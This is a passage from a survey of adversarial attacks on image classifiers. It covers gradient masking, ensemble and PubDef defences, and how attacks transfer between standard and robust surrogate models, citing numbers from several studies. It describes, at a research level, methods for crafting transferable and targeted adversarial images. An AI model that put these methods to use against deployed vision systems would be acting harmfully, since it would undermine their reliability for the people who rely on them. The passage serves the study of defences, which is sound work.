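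They examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained this way on ImageNet for an earlier paper. The attack lowers the loss for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the share of images each network got wrong at an L∞ budget of 16/256, including images it gets wrong without an attack.

| Attack | Standard network | Single-step adversarial training |
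|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, direct | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, built on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, direct | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step, direct | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The specially trained network looks almost immune to the direct single-step attack, but the same attack does more damage when the attacker computes it on a different, undefended network. This suggests gradient masking, since an attacker who can see the target's parameters should normally do better than one who can't. If the attacker moves the image a short distance at random before computing the gradient, the image leaves the sharply curved region and the error rate rises to 64.8%.

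The trained network's input gradients were larger on average than the standard network's, with a norm of 0.17 against 0.10, so small gradients weren't the cause. But its gradients were less informative. The cosine similarity between the single-step perturbation and one from an iterative attack averaged 0.02 in the trained network, compared with 0.13 in the standard network.

Because of masking, anyone who tested this network only with direct single-step attacks would have overestimated its resistance to transferred attacks. The defences below can lead to the opposite error. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise testing every defence both directly and by transfer.

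### Ensemble adversarial training

The single-step method fails because the network in training also determines how strong its own training attacks are. Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by taking many of the attacks from other networks, since the network in training can't weaken those attacks. They replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial ones, taken sometimes from the current network and sometimes from one of several pretrained networks with fixed parameters.

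To test the trained networks, they built attacks on three networks that they hadn't used in training (Inception v4 and two ResNets) and on all three combined. With five attack methods, this made 20 attacks. For each trained network, they reported the error rate under the attack that caused the most errors. The figures here are for Inception ResNet v2.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under the best transferred attack |
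|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

After ensemble adversarial training, the best transferred attack added only 6.8 points to the clean error rate, compared with 24.8 for the standard network, and clean accuracy hardly changed. However, the network was still not robust to direct attacks. Iterative attacks and attacks with a random first step produced error rates similar to those of the single-step network, which misclassified well over half of the images.

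The method's guarantee is also limited. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a network which withstands its training attacks will have bounded error on a new attack, provided the new attack is not "much stronger" than those on average. In 2017 the attacks that transferred best were single-step ones, because iterative attacks fitted their surrogate models too closely. Later attacks transfer far better, so the 27.0% is not a safe estimate of what an attacker could achieve today.

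In a competition at the NIPS conference that year, a defence's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. The winning defence in the final round, which cleaned images before classifying them, averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% against some of them. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image and passed it to the network trained by Tramèr and colleagues.

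### Ensembles with different weaknesses

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, a defender can leave those features in place and reduce the sharing instead. Yang and colleagues tried this with ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image by averaging their predicted probabilities. They started from ordinary ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 and then repeated the following steps:

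1. Pick two training images at random.
2. Alter the first image, within an L∞ budget, until an inner layer of one network responds to it much as it responds to the second image.
3. Train the other networks to give the altered image the first image's label.
4. Do the same with each network in turn supplying the altered images.

DVERGE, named for diversifying vulnerabilities, trains several networks together on altered images. Each altered image still looks like one picture but contains the non-robust features that one of the networks associates with a second picture. The other networks learn not to rely on those features, though they can still use other non-robust features.

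At a budget of 0.03, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network in Yang and colleagues' ensemble of three also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for one earlier diversification method. This is good evidence for the link between shared features and transfer, because the researchers changed which features the networks used and transfer almost disappeared. But when they trained five networks with a larger budget, 79% of the examples made on one network still fooled another.

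The experiments tested defended ensembles of eight models against transfer attacks and direct attacks. The transfer test used 30 adversarial versions of each image, built on ordinary ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The direct test used PGD on the defended ensemble itself.

| Training | Clean | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.07 | Direct, 0.01 | Direct, 0.03 |
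|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 63.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Both combined | 85.0% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

At a budget of 0.03, the DVERGE ensemble classified 65.0% of images correctly under transferred attacks and 10.7% under direct attack. Its designers deliberately left exploitable weaknesses in its members to keep the accuracy that non-robust features provide. The ensemble's advantage over standard training also shrinks quickly as the budget grows, while the adversarially trained ensemble loses much less.

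When Yang and colleagues then gave the attacker surrogates trained with DVERGE, accuracy at a budget of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. About half of the apparent resistance therefore depended on the attacker using ordinary surrogates, and an attacker who knows about the defence can avoid them.

Diversity explains only part of the remaining resistance, because each member also becomes somewhat robust on its own by training on perturbed images. Yang and colleagues found that altering images to match a network's early layers produced more robust members, while matching its last layers produced less transfer between members. The early-layer version resisted outside attacks better: its accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 37.3% when they matched only the output layer. Low transfer between members is therefore an imperfect predictor of how well an ensemble resists outside attacks.

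Making networks differ is also difficult. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao and Fang (2020) studied ensembles whose members train on differently transformed images. Attacks still transferred between members when the transformations were reversible. The ensembles became modestly more robust, mainly because of irreversible transformations, which destroy some information. Adding more members didn't help.

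Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, also transform the training data, but in a more targeted way. Their method, which they call "weakness allocation", uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, to alter the data so that each member ends up with different non-robust features. Unlike DVERGE, it trains each network separately, without exchanging altered images. They report better accuracy under attack than most earlier ensemble methods, with high clean accuracy. A Fourier transform is itself reversible, so if Liao and Fang are right, any gain must come from the changes the method makes to the wave patterns. Because the method aims to spread weaknesses across members rather than remove them, success against transferred attacks wouldn't show that the members had become robust.

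### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues expect an ordinary attacker to download a public model and use it as the surrogate. They assume the attacker can't train a model or send many queries to the target. Their method, PubDef, trains a single network on clean images and PGD examples made in advance on a few public models. Those examples don't depend on the network being trained, so the trainer can compute them once and reuse them.

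The choice of public models matters more than their number. For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues used four: one with standard training, one adversarially trained in the L∞ norm, one in the L2 norm, and one trained to withstand corruptions such as blur and noise. They then tested the network against 264 attacks, from 11 methods and 24 public models, and reported its accuracy under the most damaging attack. They compared it with the RobustBench models whose clean accuracy appears above.

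| Dataset | PubDef, clean | PubDef, worst transferred attack | Adversarial training, worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and the worst attack lowers its accuracy by 7.5 points. Older ensemble defences did much worse in the same test. DVERGE without adversarial training, for example, kept 33.4% accuracy, partly because the attacks came from a much wider range of surrogates, including robust ones.

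PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, and its accuracy was 1.7 points lower under the others on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred attacks occupy a small part of the space available to an attacker, so a few examples cover most of that part. Their measurements support this better for L2-trained surrogates, where perturbations from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, than for standard surrogates, where the average was 0.04.

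The network's resistance depended on which kinds of public model were used in training. Leaving out the standard model lowered accuracy under the worst attack from 88.6% to 83.4%. Leaving out the L2-trained model lowered it to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it to 56.9%. In each case the worst attack came from the kind of model left out. The network had evidently learned to withstand particular families of perturbation, and this protected it only partly against others.

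Sitawarin and colleagues also tried training a network so that its input gradients point in different directions from those of the public models. This network kept 49.9% accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% for PubDef. Reducing gradient alignment in general seems to be a less efficient defence than training on the attacks themselves.

PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% under direct PGD with enough steps. It is also weak against query attacks unless the defender adds a separate protection. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and possibly get around PubDef. They present it as a defence for models whose parameters stay secret, and it works well in that setting.

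The gap between 88.6% and 0% means that resistance to transferred attacks doesn't by itself show that a model lacks non-robust features. PubDef may use fragile features that public models don't share, or it may have learned to discount only the changes that attacks on public models usually make. Its failure under direct attack doesn't prove that it relies on useful non-robust features either, since Nakkiran's overfitted network was just as fragile on data that had no non-robust features. The relabelling experiment could help settle this. If a new network trained on PubDef's own adversarial examples, with fixed wrong labels, classified ordinary photographs correctly, PubDef would have to be using non-robust features that help it predict the label.

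## Standard and robust models attacking each other

PubDef's results showed that the attacker's choice of surrogate matters a great deal. According to the non-robust-features account, attacks should transfer between standard models, mostly fail from standard surrogates to robust targets, and transfer between robust models if the budget is large enough to disturb robust features. How well attacks transfer from a robust surrogate to a standard target should depend on how much the target relies on robust features, as it did for attacks from model C in the toy example.

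Two studies have measured transfer on ImageNet for all four pairings of standard and robust models. Their results agree with each other and with the non-robust features account, except when a robust surrogate attacks a standard target, where the two studies reach opposite conclusions.

### Two ImageNet comparisons

Djilani and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 5,000 validation images with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and measured the share of predictions that changed. They ran each attack with two surrogates, a standard WideResNet-101-2 (a wide, 101-layer residual network) and a robust network of the same design. The targets were a standard ResNet-50 and four robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Nine of the eleven attacks were pure transfer attacks. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, combine several surrogates with queries to the target.

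Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with standard versions. They used four small networks as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, with a standard and a robust version of each. They ran one attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), at a budget of 16/255 on 2,000 images, two from each ImageNet class. At each step, MIG averages the gradients of 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, multiplies the average by the pixel values, and adds the result to a running total that sets the direction of the next step. The paper reports the target's accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

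| Surrogate and target | Predictions changed, ε = 4/255 | Target accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Share of clean accuracy lost, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 60.1% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard to robust | 1.5% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust to robust | 7.9% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust to standard | 24.9% | 26.6% | 66% |

The first column of figures averages Djilani and colleagues' eleven attacks over one standard target or four robust ones. The other two columns come from Awad and colleagues, whose standard targets averaged 78.3% accuracy on clean images and whose robust targets averaged 64.3%. The last column corrects for this difference in clean accuracy. Because the two studies' budgets differ by a factor of four, the best comparison between them is which surrogate did better against each kind of target, rather than how large the numbers are.

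### Standard surrogates against standard targets

Attacks transfer easily between standard models, even at the smaller budget. With a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate, PGD with momentum changed 57.8% of a ResNet-50's predictions. The strongest pure transfer attack, LGV, changed 90.1%. LGV retrains the surrogate for a few epochs at a high learning rate, saves many copies along the way, and attacks them together. The weakest attack, which applies the same perturbation to every image, changed only 8.9%. At 16/255, these attacks changed between 71% and almost 100% of predictions.

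(One of the tables in this study credits an attack called Admix with 99.95% at 4/255. Another gives 77.9%, which is more believable, because the same attack reached only 98.3% with four times the budget.)

Awad and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the architectures of the two models. Attacks crafted on a standard DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while attacks crafted on a small vision transformer cut it only to 34.3%. The small transformer's attacks worked better against a large vision transformer, cutting its accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 43.9% to 60.4% for attacks from the three convolutional surrogates.

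*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) used attack transfer to measure how similar 69 architectures are to one another. Changing the architecture affected the similarity score more than changing the random starting weights or the training settings. Standard models therefore seem to share more non-robust features when their designs are related, and a test on one closely related pair will overstate how well attacks transfer in general.

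### Standard surrogates against robust targets

Djilani and colleagues tested nine robust models against attacks built on standard surrogates. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against three of them at 4/255. Swin-L, a large vision transformer, ranked first on the leaderboard when they selected their targets. The ensemble, which combines a robust model with a standard one, ranked second.

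| Attack | Robust ResNet-50 | Swin-L | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pure transfer attacks | 1.0–2.9% | 0.2–1.1% | 0.6–2.7% |
| BASES (ten surrogates plus queries) | 2.8% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| TREMBA (four surrogates plus queries) | 3.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| SignFlip (queries only, top label) | 4.3% | 1.7% | not tabulated |
| Square (queries only, scores) | 16.1% | 8.7% | not tabulated |
| AutoAttack (full access) | 43.8% | 26.0% | 25.5% |

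Square makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help, using up to 1,000 queries per image and no surrogate. It fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 16.1% of images, so the model has weaknesses within the perturbation budget that attacks on standard surrogates miss. AutoAttack, which has access to the model's parameters, fooled it on 43.8%. If the ResNet-50 resisted transferred attacks only because it is robust in general, the success rates of transferred attacks, Square and AutoAttack should be much closer together.

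AutoAttack's figures may be shares of a different total from the transfer figures. AutoAttack left the ResNet-50 with 35.0% accuracy. If its 43.8% success rate were a share of all images, the model's clean accuracy would be about 79%, which is implausibly high for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If the 43.8% is a share of the images the model first classified correctly, clean accuracy would be about 62%. Converting the transfer figures to the same basis would multiply them by at most 1.6, so the gap would still be very large.

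The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places, though not in ways that change the main result. The introduction says that LGV's success rate fell from 87.4% to 2.2% under a simple defence, but the first figure is for a standard ResNet-50 and the second is for a robust ResNet-18. For a robust ResNet-50, two tables give 1.3% and three others give 2.9%. The text gives Square's success rate as about 79% both against the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255 and in a test at 16/255, so it's unclear how much adversarial training reduced it.

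More computation didn't help the attacker much. With four times the computation, BASES and TREMBA succeeded on 2.6% and 5.2% of images against the robust ResNet-50. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 helped more. The ten pure transfer attacks then succeeded on 10–18% of images against the ResNet-50 and 2–7% against Swin-L, while TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% and 16.4%. Running the attacks for five times as many steps at that budget added at most a few percentage points.

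The larger budget allows a better test of whether general robustness explains the resistance. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, and direct PGD at 5/255 reduced the average accuracy of the eight robust targets to 10.1%. Attacks from standard surrogates at 16/255 still left them at 48.1%. These models can hardly withstand 16/255 attacks in general, so they must be resisting because attacks on standard surrogates mostly change patterns that they don't use, as the non-robust-features account predicts. Model C in the toy example behaved the same way.

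### What makes a robust target harder to fool

Model size made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Among three residual networks with the same basic adversarial training, AutoAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images against the smallest and 42.9% against the largest, and Square's success rate fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. Most of the pure transfer attacks succeeded slightly more often against the largest network than against the smallest. Djilani and colleagues also compared four much bigger models and found that size had no consistent effect on any attack except AutoAttack.

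The training recipe seems to matter more. The four bigger models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, were trained with a recipe that combines adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, large-scale pretraining and weight averaging. No pure transfer attack succeeded on more than 1.1% of images against any of them, and Square succeeded on about 9%. These models also have newer architectures and several times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. There is also little room for improvement when every transfer attack succeeds on less than 3% of images.

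AutoAttack succeeded against the ensemble less often than against any of the other eight models. But BASES succeeded against the ensemble more often than against any of the others, including the old ResNet-18, which AutoAttack fooled twice as often as the ensemble. Six other attacks from standard surrogates also fooled the ensemble more often than the robust ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's standard component makes it vulnerable to attacks built on similar models.

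The non-robust features account would predict this, because the standard component presumably still uses those features. The absolute risk is small, since even BASES changed under 5% of the ensemble's predictions. But a leaderboard based on direct attacks ranked the ensemble above models that better resist attacks crafted on standard surrogates, so rankings from direct attacks don't always match how well defences resist transfer attacks.

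### Robust surrogates against robust targets

An attacker who expects a robust target should use a robust surrogate. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, switching to robust surrogates raised the average success rate against robust targets from 1.5% to 7.9%. The tables give a gain of 6.46 points. (The paper's text gives both 6.42 and 6.49.)

| Robust target | Standard surrogates | Robust surrogates |
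|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Swin-L | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| Ensemble | 2.5% | 6.4% |

The Ghost attack randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections at each step. Against ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, it went from 0.5% to 9.2%. The best result against Swin-L was 12.6%, from BASES, but one of its robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller model with the same design and training recipe. A real attacker may not have a surrogate so similar to the target. Even 12.6% is less than half of AutoAttack's 26.0%.

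The ensemble's ranking also changed, from the easiest of the four to fool with standard surrogates to the hardest with robust ones. Nine of the eleven attacks with robust surrogates did better against Swin-L than against the ensemble, or the two results were within a tenth of a point. This supports the idea that the ensemble's extra weakness comes from non-robust features in its standard component, because an attack on a robust surrogate would mostly leave those features unchanged.

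LGV gained almost nothing from starting with a robust surrogate because its retraining phase doesn't include adversarial training, so the retrained copies lose their robustness. When Djilani and colleagues tested ten of these copies, AutoAttack fooled all of them on every image. Ten copies that the Ghost attack made from the same robust network kept an average accuracy of 51.5%.

| Attack | Surrogate's own accuracy under AutoAttack | Success against robust targets | Success against standard ResNet-50 |
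|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 51.5% | 6.7–14.2% | 18.0% |
| LGV | 0% | 1.6–4.9% | 81.3% |

The architecture and original training were identical, so neither can explain the difference. The experiment is imperfect because the attacks also differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that a surrogate must be robust at the time of the attack to be useful against robust targets.

Awad and colleagues found the same pattern without exception. Attacks from robust surrogates left robust targets with at most 27.8% accuracy, while attacks from standard surrogates left them with at least 38.9%. This also agrees with the PGD results in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*.

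Attacks still transferred better between models with similar architectures. Robust convolutional surrogates cut the accuracy of robust convolutional targets to an average of 9.0%, but left the robust transformer at about 19%. The small robust transformer cut the larger one to 6.9% (the figure in the detailed results; the text gives 11.95%), but left the convolutional targets at about 24%.

Awad and colleagues call this a security paradox, because adversarial training protects one model while giving attackers a better surrogate to use against others. Their warning about surrogates is reasonable, but the large drop in accuracy partly reflects a perturbation budget eight times larger than the one their models had trained against. At 4/255, against the much stronger defences in the other study, the best attack from a robust surrogate succeeded on 14.4% of images, while several attacks from standard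 surrogates fooled an undefended model on more than 60%. Under those conditions, adversarial training was clearly worth using, even if other models were trained the same way.

### Do robust models learn the same features?

If shared features explain transfer, robust models should resemble one another. Djilani and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they computed the cosine similarity between the input gradients of each surrogate and each target on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the two robust models differed greatly in design and size. According to the formula that Demontis and colleagues derived, attacks on robust targets should therefore transfer better from robust surrogates than from standard ones.

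Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared what networks compute internally. Natural photographs make this difficult because features occur together in them. One network might recognise dogs by their fur and another by their ears, yet both would respond similarly to any ordinary picture of a dog. To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used image inversion, essentially the activation-matching method that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robustified dataset. It alters an unrelated image, giving it only the features that network A uses. They then ran network B on the altered image and compared B's activations with A's.

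If B relies on other features, it won't find them in the altered image and will respond differently. Measured this way, networks with different architectures were less alike than earlier measurements had suggested, but they became more alike as they became more robust. *A better index of similarity*, Jones's summary of the work, reports that a more robust network is more similar to networks of every other architecture, however robust those networks are.

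Jones and colleagues describe an asymmetric overlap between the representations of robust and standard networks, and conclude that the two are highly entangled. A natural interpretation is that standard networks use many of the same robust features and add fragile ones of their own. If so, an attack on a standard surrogate would mostly change features that a robust model does not use, while an attack on a robust surrogate would change features that both kinds of model use.

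*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports the same conclusion with smaller images. It examines which changes to an image leave two networks' internal responses the same. On CIFAR-10, ResNets trained with the same loss shared many of these invariances, whether the training was standard or adversarial, but a standard and an adversarially trained network shared fewer. With adversarial training, even ResNets and VGG networks shared a high proportion.

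*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested how consistently models become more similar as they become more robust. It compared models trained at several L2 budgets, using four measures of similarity instead of one. On ImageNet, all four increased with robustness. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the trend held for inverted images, but for ordinary images only one measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours, was significantly correlated with robustness.

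More surprisingly, the models' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. Two models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree, so lower accuracy could explain part of this, but not all of it. Klabunde and colleagues removed the last layer from the most robust ImageNet models and trained a new linear classifier on the previous layer's activations. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, yet they agreed with one another more often than the original robust models or the standard ones did. The robust models had evidently learned similar features but combined them differently in the last layer.

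This might also explain why attacks between robust models transfer better than attacks from standard surrogates but are still much less effective than direct attacks. A perturbation built on one robust model would change features that another also uses, but the second model's last layer might still give the right answer. This is conjecture, because Klabunde and colleagues didn't run transfer attacks, and they trained their models against L2 perturbations, while both transfer studies used L∞ attacks.

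### Robust surrogates against standard targets

The two studies disagree on whether robust surrogates help attacks on standard models. Djilani and colleagues found that all eleven attacks did worse from robust surrogates, with success rates falling by an average of 35.2 points. BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9% and Ghost from 49.4% to 18.0%. Among the strong attacks, LGV's success rate fell least, from 87.4% to 81.3%, but its surrogates had stopped being robust. Awad and colleagues found that attacks from robust surrogates reduced the standard targets' average accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for attacks from standard surrogates. Robust surrogates did better in 27 of the 32 combinations of surrogate and target.

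The different measures can't account for this. Each study compared two surrogates on the same target and the same images, so the target's clean accuracy was the same for both. Counting changed predictions also includes switches from one wrong label to another. But a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies only about a fifth to a quarter of ImageNet images before any attack, so even if all of those switched under one surrogate and none under the other, they would produce a gap of less than 35 points. Measures and clean accuracy matter more when comparing different targets. For example, they account for some of the difference between the 13.2% accuracy of robust targets and the 26.6% of standard ones under attack from robust surrogates.

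The choice of attack is a possible but weak explanation. MIG was designed to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, and it may work unusually well with robust surrogates. However, the eleven attacks in the other study used quite different techniques and all worked better with standard surrogates, so it would be odd if changing the attack alone reversed the result.

The perturbation budget and the strength of adversarial training are more promising explanations, and they probably work together. The robust WideResNet-101-2 is hard to attack at 4/255 because that budget is often too small to change its robust features. Even AutoAttack left its Ghost copies with about half their accuracy, so many of the perturbations in that study probably failed on their own surrogate. The robust surrogates used by Awad and colleagues were much weaker. Direct PGD reduced their average accuracy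 to 11.5% at 4/255 and 6.7% at 5/255, so the 16/255 budget in the transfer test was more than enough.

Weak adversarial training could help in a second way. By the theorem of Ilyas and colleagues, a model trained against small changes relies less on fragile features but still uses them. An attack on such a model would change robust features and also some of the fragile ones that standard targets rely on. Djilani and colleagues tested only highly robust surrogates and note that mildly robust ones may behave differently.

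Related architectures may also explain part of the conflict. The only standard target in the 4/255 comparison was a ResNet-50, and the standard surrogate for most of the attacks was a wider and deeper network of the same family. This favors the standard surrogate, because related networks seem to share more non-robust features. The detailed results of Awad and colleagues fit this explanation. When a standard DenseNet, EfficientNet or vision transformer attacked a larger standard model of its own kind, it left the target at 18.9% accuracy on average, compared with 24.8% for the robust version of the same surrogate. In the other 29 combinations, robust surrogates did better, leaving targets at 26.8% accuracy on average, compared with 34.3% for standard surrogates.

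Even so, the advantage of standard surrogates within a family was about six points, far short of 35. There was also an exception. The MobileNetV2 surrogate did better against MobileNetV3 when it was robust, although the two share a name. (Awad and colleagues say that MobileNetV3 borrows parts of its design from EfficientNet, and the standard EfficientNet surrogate cut its accuracy to 5.4%.)

The most likely explanation is that robust surrogates worked for Awad and colleagues because the budget was large and the adversarial training weak, and failed for Djilani and colleagues because the budget was small, the adversarial training strong and the architectures related. This is still conjecture, because each study tested robust surrogates at only one budget. Djilani and colleagues used 4/255, while Awad and colleagues used 16/255 with surrogates that had all trained at 2/255. To separate the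 causes, a study would need to train one architecture at several strengths and run the same attack from each version, at both budgets, against related and unrelated standard targets.

An attacker may not know whether the target is robust. Results from Awad and colleagues suggest that at 16/255, a robust surrogate is usually the better choice whether the target is standard or robust. At 4/255, the wrong choice lowers the success rate by about 35 points against a standard target but only 6.5 against a robust one. At that size, an attacker who has a single attempt and cares only about the average success rate should therefore use a standard surrogate unless the target is at least 85% likely to be robust.

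## Slightly robust surrogates

Djilani and colleagues found that attacks built on highly robust surrogates transfer poorly to standard models. But attacks built on surrogates trained against much smaller changes can fool standard models far more often than attacks built on a standard surrogate, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation challenges the idea that standard models share most of their non-robust features.

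### Training against tiny changes

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) built targeted attacks on ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. One had standard training, and the other nine had adversarial training with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5.

The smaller training budgets allow only tiny changes. An L2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over a resized photograph, moves each value by about 0.07 of a pixel level, and saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it. The attacks could change every value by 16 levels, an L2 distance of up to about 24. A surrogate trained at 0.1 is therefore slightly robust only in a technical sense, since the attacker's budget can be about 240 times its training budget.

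Springer and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, each from a different class, and randomly chose a wrong label as the target for each. They then ran an attack for 300 steps to raise the surrogate's raw score for the target label. At each step, the attack randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image, blurred the gradient, and added momentum from earlier steps. The table shows how often other networks gave the attacked images their target labels.

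| Target | Standard surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks, average | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The most surprising target is CLIP, which learns to match images with written descriptions and wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. Attacks from a ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 1 still produced the attacker's chosen label about a quarter of the time.

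Attacks from the surrogate trained at a budget of 0.1 worked better on all eight convolutional targets than attacks from the one trained at 1, and success kept falling at budgets above 1. The surrogate trained at 1 worked better on the two transformers in the table. Attacks from the standard surrogate failed against adversarially trained targets, and success rose as the surrogate became more robust.

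The best training budget also depends on the attack, so 0.1 is not always the right value. When Springer and colleagues used the more common cross-entropy loss, average success against the eight convolutional networks was 12.8% from the standard surrogate, 53.5% from the one trained at 0.1 and 61.2% from the one trained at 1. With either loss, some adversarial training helped a great deal.

The gains seem to be largest for targeted attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a companion paper by the same researchers, reported only a slight benefit for untargeted attacks with plain PGD on CIFAR-10. Targeted attacks mostly failed from a standard surrogate but did much better when the surrogate had been trained at about 1/16.

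### Do slightly robust models share more features?

Springer and colleagues explain the rise and fall in transfer by the features each surrogate uses. A standard network learns many fragile features, and another standard network may learn different ones. Slight adversarial training removes the most fragile features, and the remaining ones overlap with those of every network they tested. Stronger training also removes features that standard targets still rely on, so an attack on a highly robust surrogate does not alter those features.

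A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a standard model's input gradient has a component of 10 along fragile features that only this model uses, 3 along moderately fragile features that all standard models use, and 1 along robust features. A slightly robust surrogate has lost the first component, and a highly robust one has kept only the last. The cosine between the surrogate's gradient and a standard target's is then

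- 0.09 for a standard surrogate,
- 0.30 for a slightly robust surrogate,
- 0.10 for a highly robust surrogate.

By the first-order formula for transfer, a small L2 attack from the slightly robust surrogate would raise the target's loss about three times as much as an attack from either of the others. The standard surrogate's attack transfers poorly because most of the perturbation goes into features that the target doesn't have.

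If standard models shared all their fragile features, a standard surrogate would match a standard target best, and any adversarial training would make the surrogate worse. The explanation of the peak therefore requires many fragile features to be particular to one network. This weakens the premise that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features, but doesn't remove it, because the moderately fragile features in the example are shared. Those features are non-robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, since the attacker can make far larger changes than those used in training at 0.1.

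To test the explanation, Springer and colleagues tried to make a network's whole internal response to one image match its response to another, not just make the labels match. They picked ten photographs to imitate and 990 to alter. For each of the 9,900 pairs, they changed the second image by up to 16/255 until the surrogate's penultimate-layer activations for it were close to those for the first. They then ran both images through another network and measured the cosine similarity between its activations for them.

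| Network examined | Standard surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 | Trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The numbers are best compared within a row, because some networks give fairly similar activations to any two photographs. In each row, similarity rises and then falls, peaking at roughly the training budgets that suit targeted attacks. For most networks, similarity is low when the surrogate had standard training. Springer and colleagues infer that attacks from standard surrogates transfer through a slight overlap, or through a few very vulnerable features, without changing most of what the target computes.

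This is reasonable evidence that slightly robust surrogates produce changes that other networks respond to in the same way. It doesn't fully establish whether the attacks transfer better because the networks share features or because slight robustness makes effective attacks easier to find. Both tests use gradients from the same surrogates, so if slight adversarial training made those gradients more reliable over long distances, both kinds of attack would improve.

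The companion paper also tests transfer when the image can change without limit. It rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images with the activation-matching method of Ilyas and colleagues, so that each image should contain only the features one particular ResNet-50 uses, and then classified them with a different, standard ResNet-50. The second network's accuracy was 58.3% when the first network had standard training, 79.9% when the first had trained at 1/16, and 56.3% when it had trained at 1. The standard network was therefore more accurate on images rebuilt from a slightly robust network's features than on those rebuilt from another standard network's features.

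Images rebuilt from a standard network still look much like the unrelated photographs they started from, so some of the errors at 58.3% may come from this leftover content rather than from a lack of shared features.

### Robust and fragile features from the same patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The texture predicts "dog" well, but a tiny change to the image can imitate it. Different networks could learn different details of the same dog, which would explain why standard networks don't fully share their fragile features, and why removing those features one by one leaves something that other networks still recognise. The alternative is that non-robust features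 respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with dogs.

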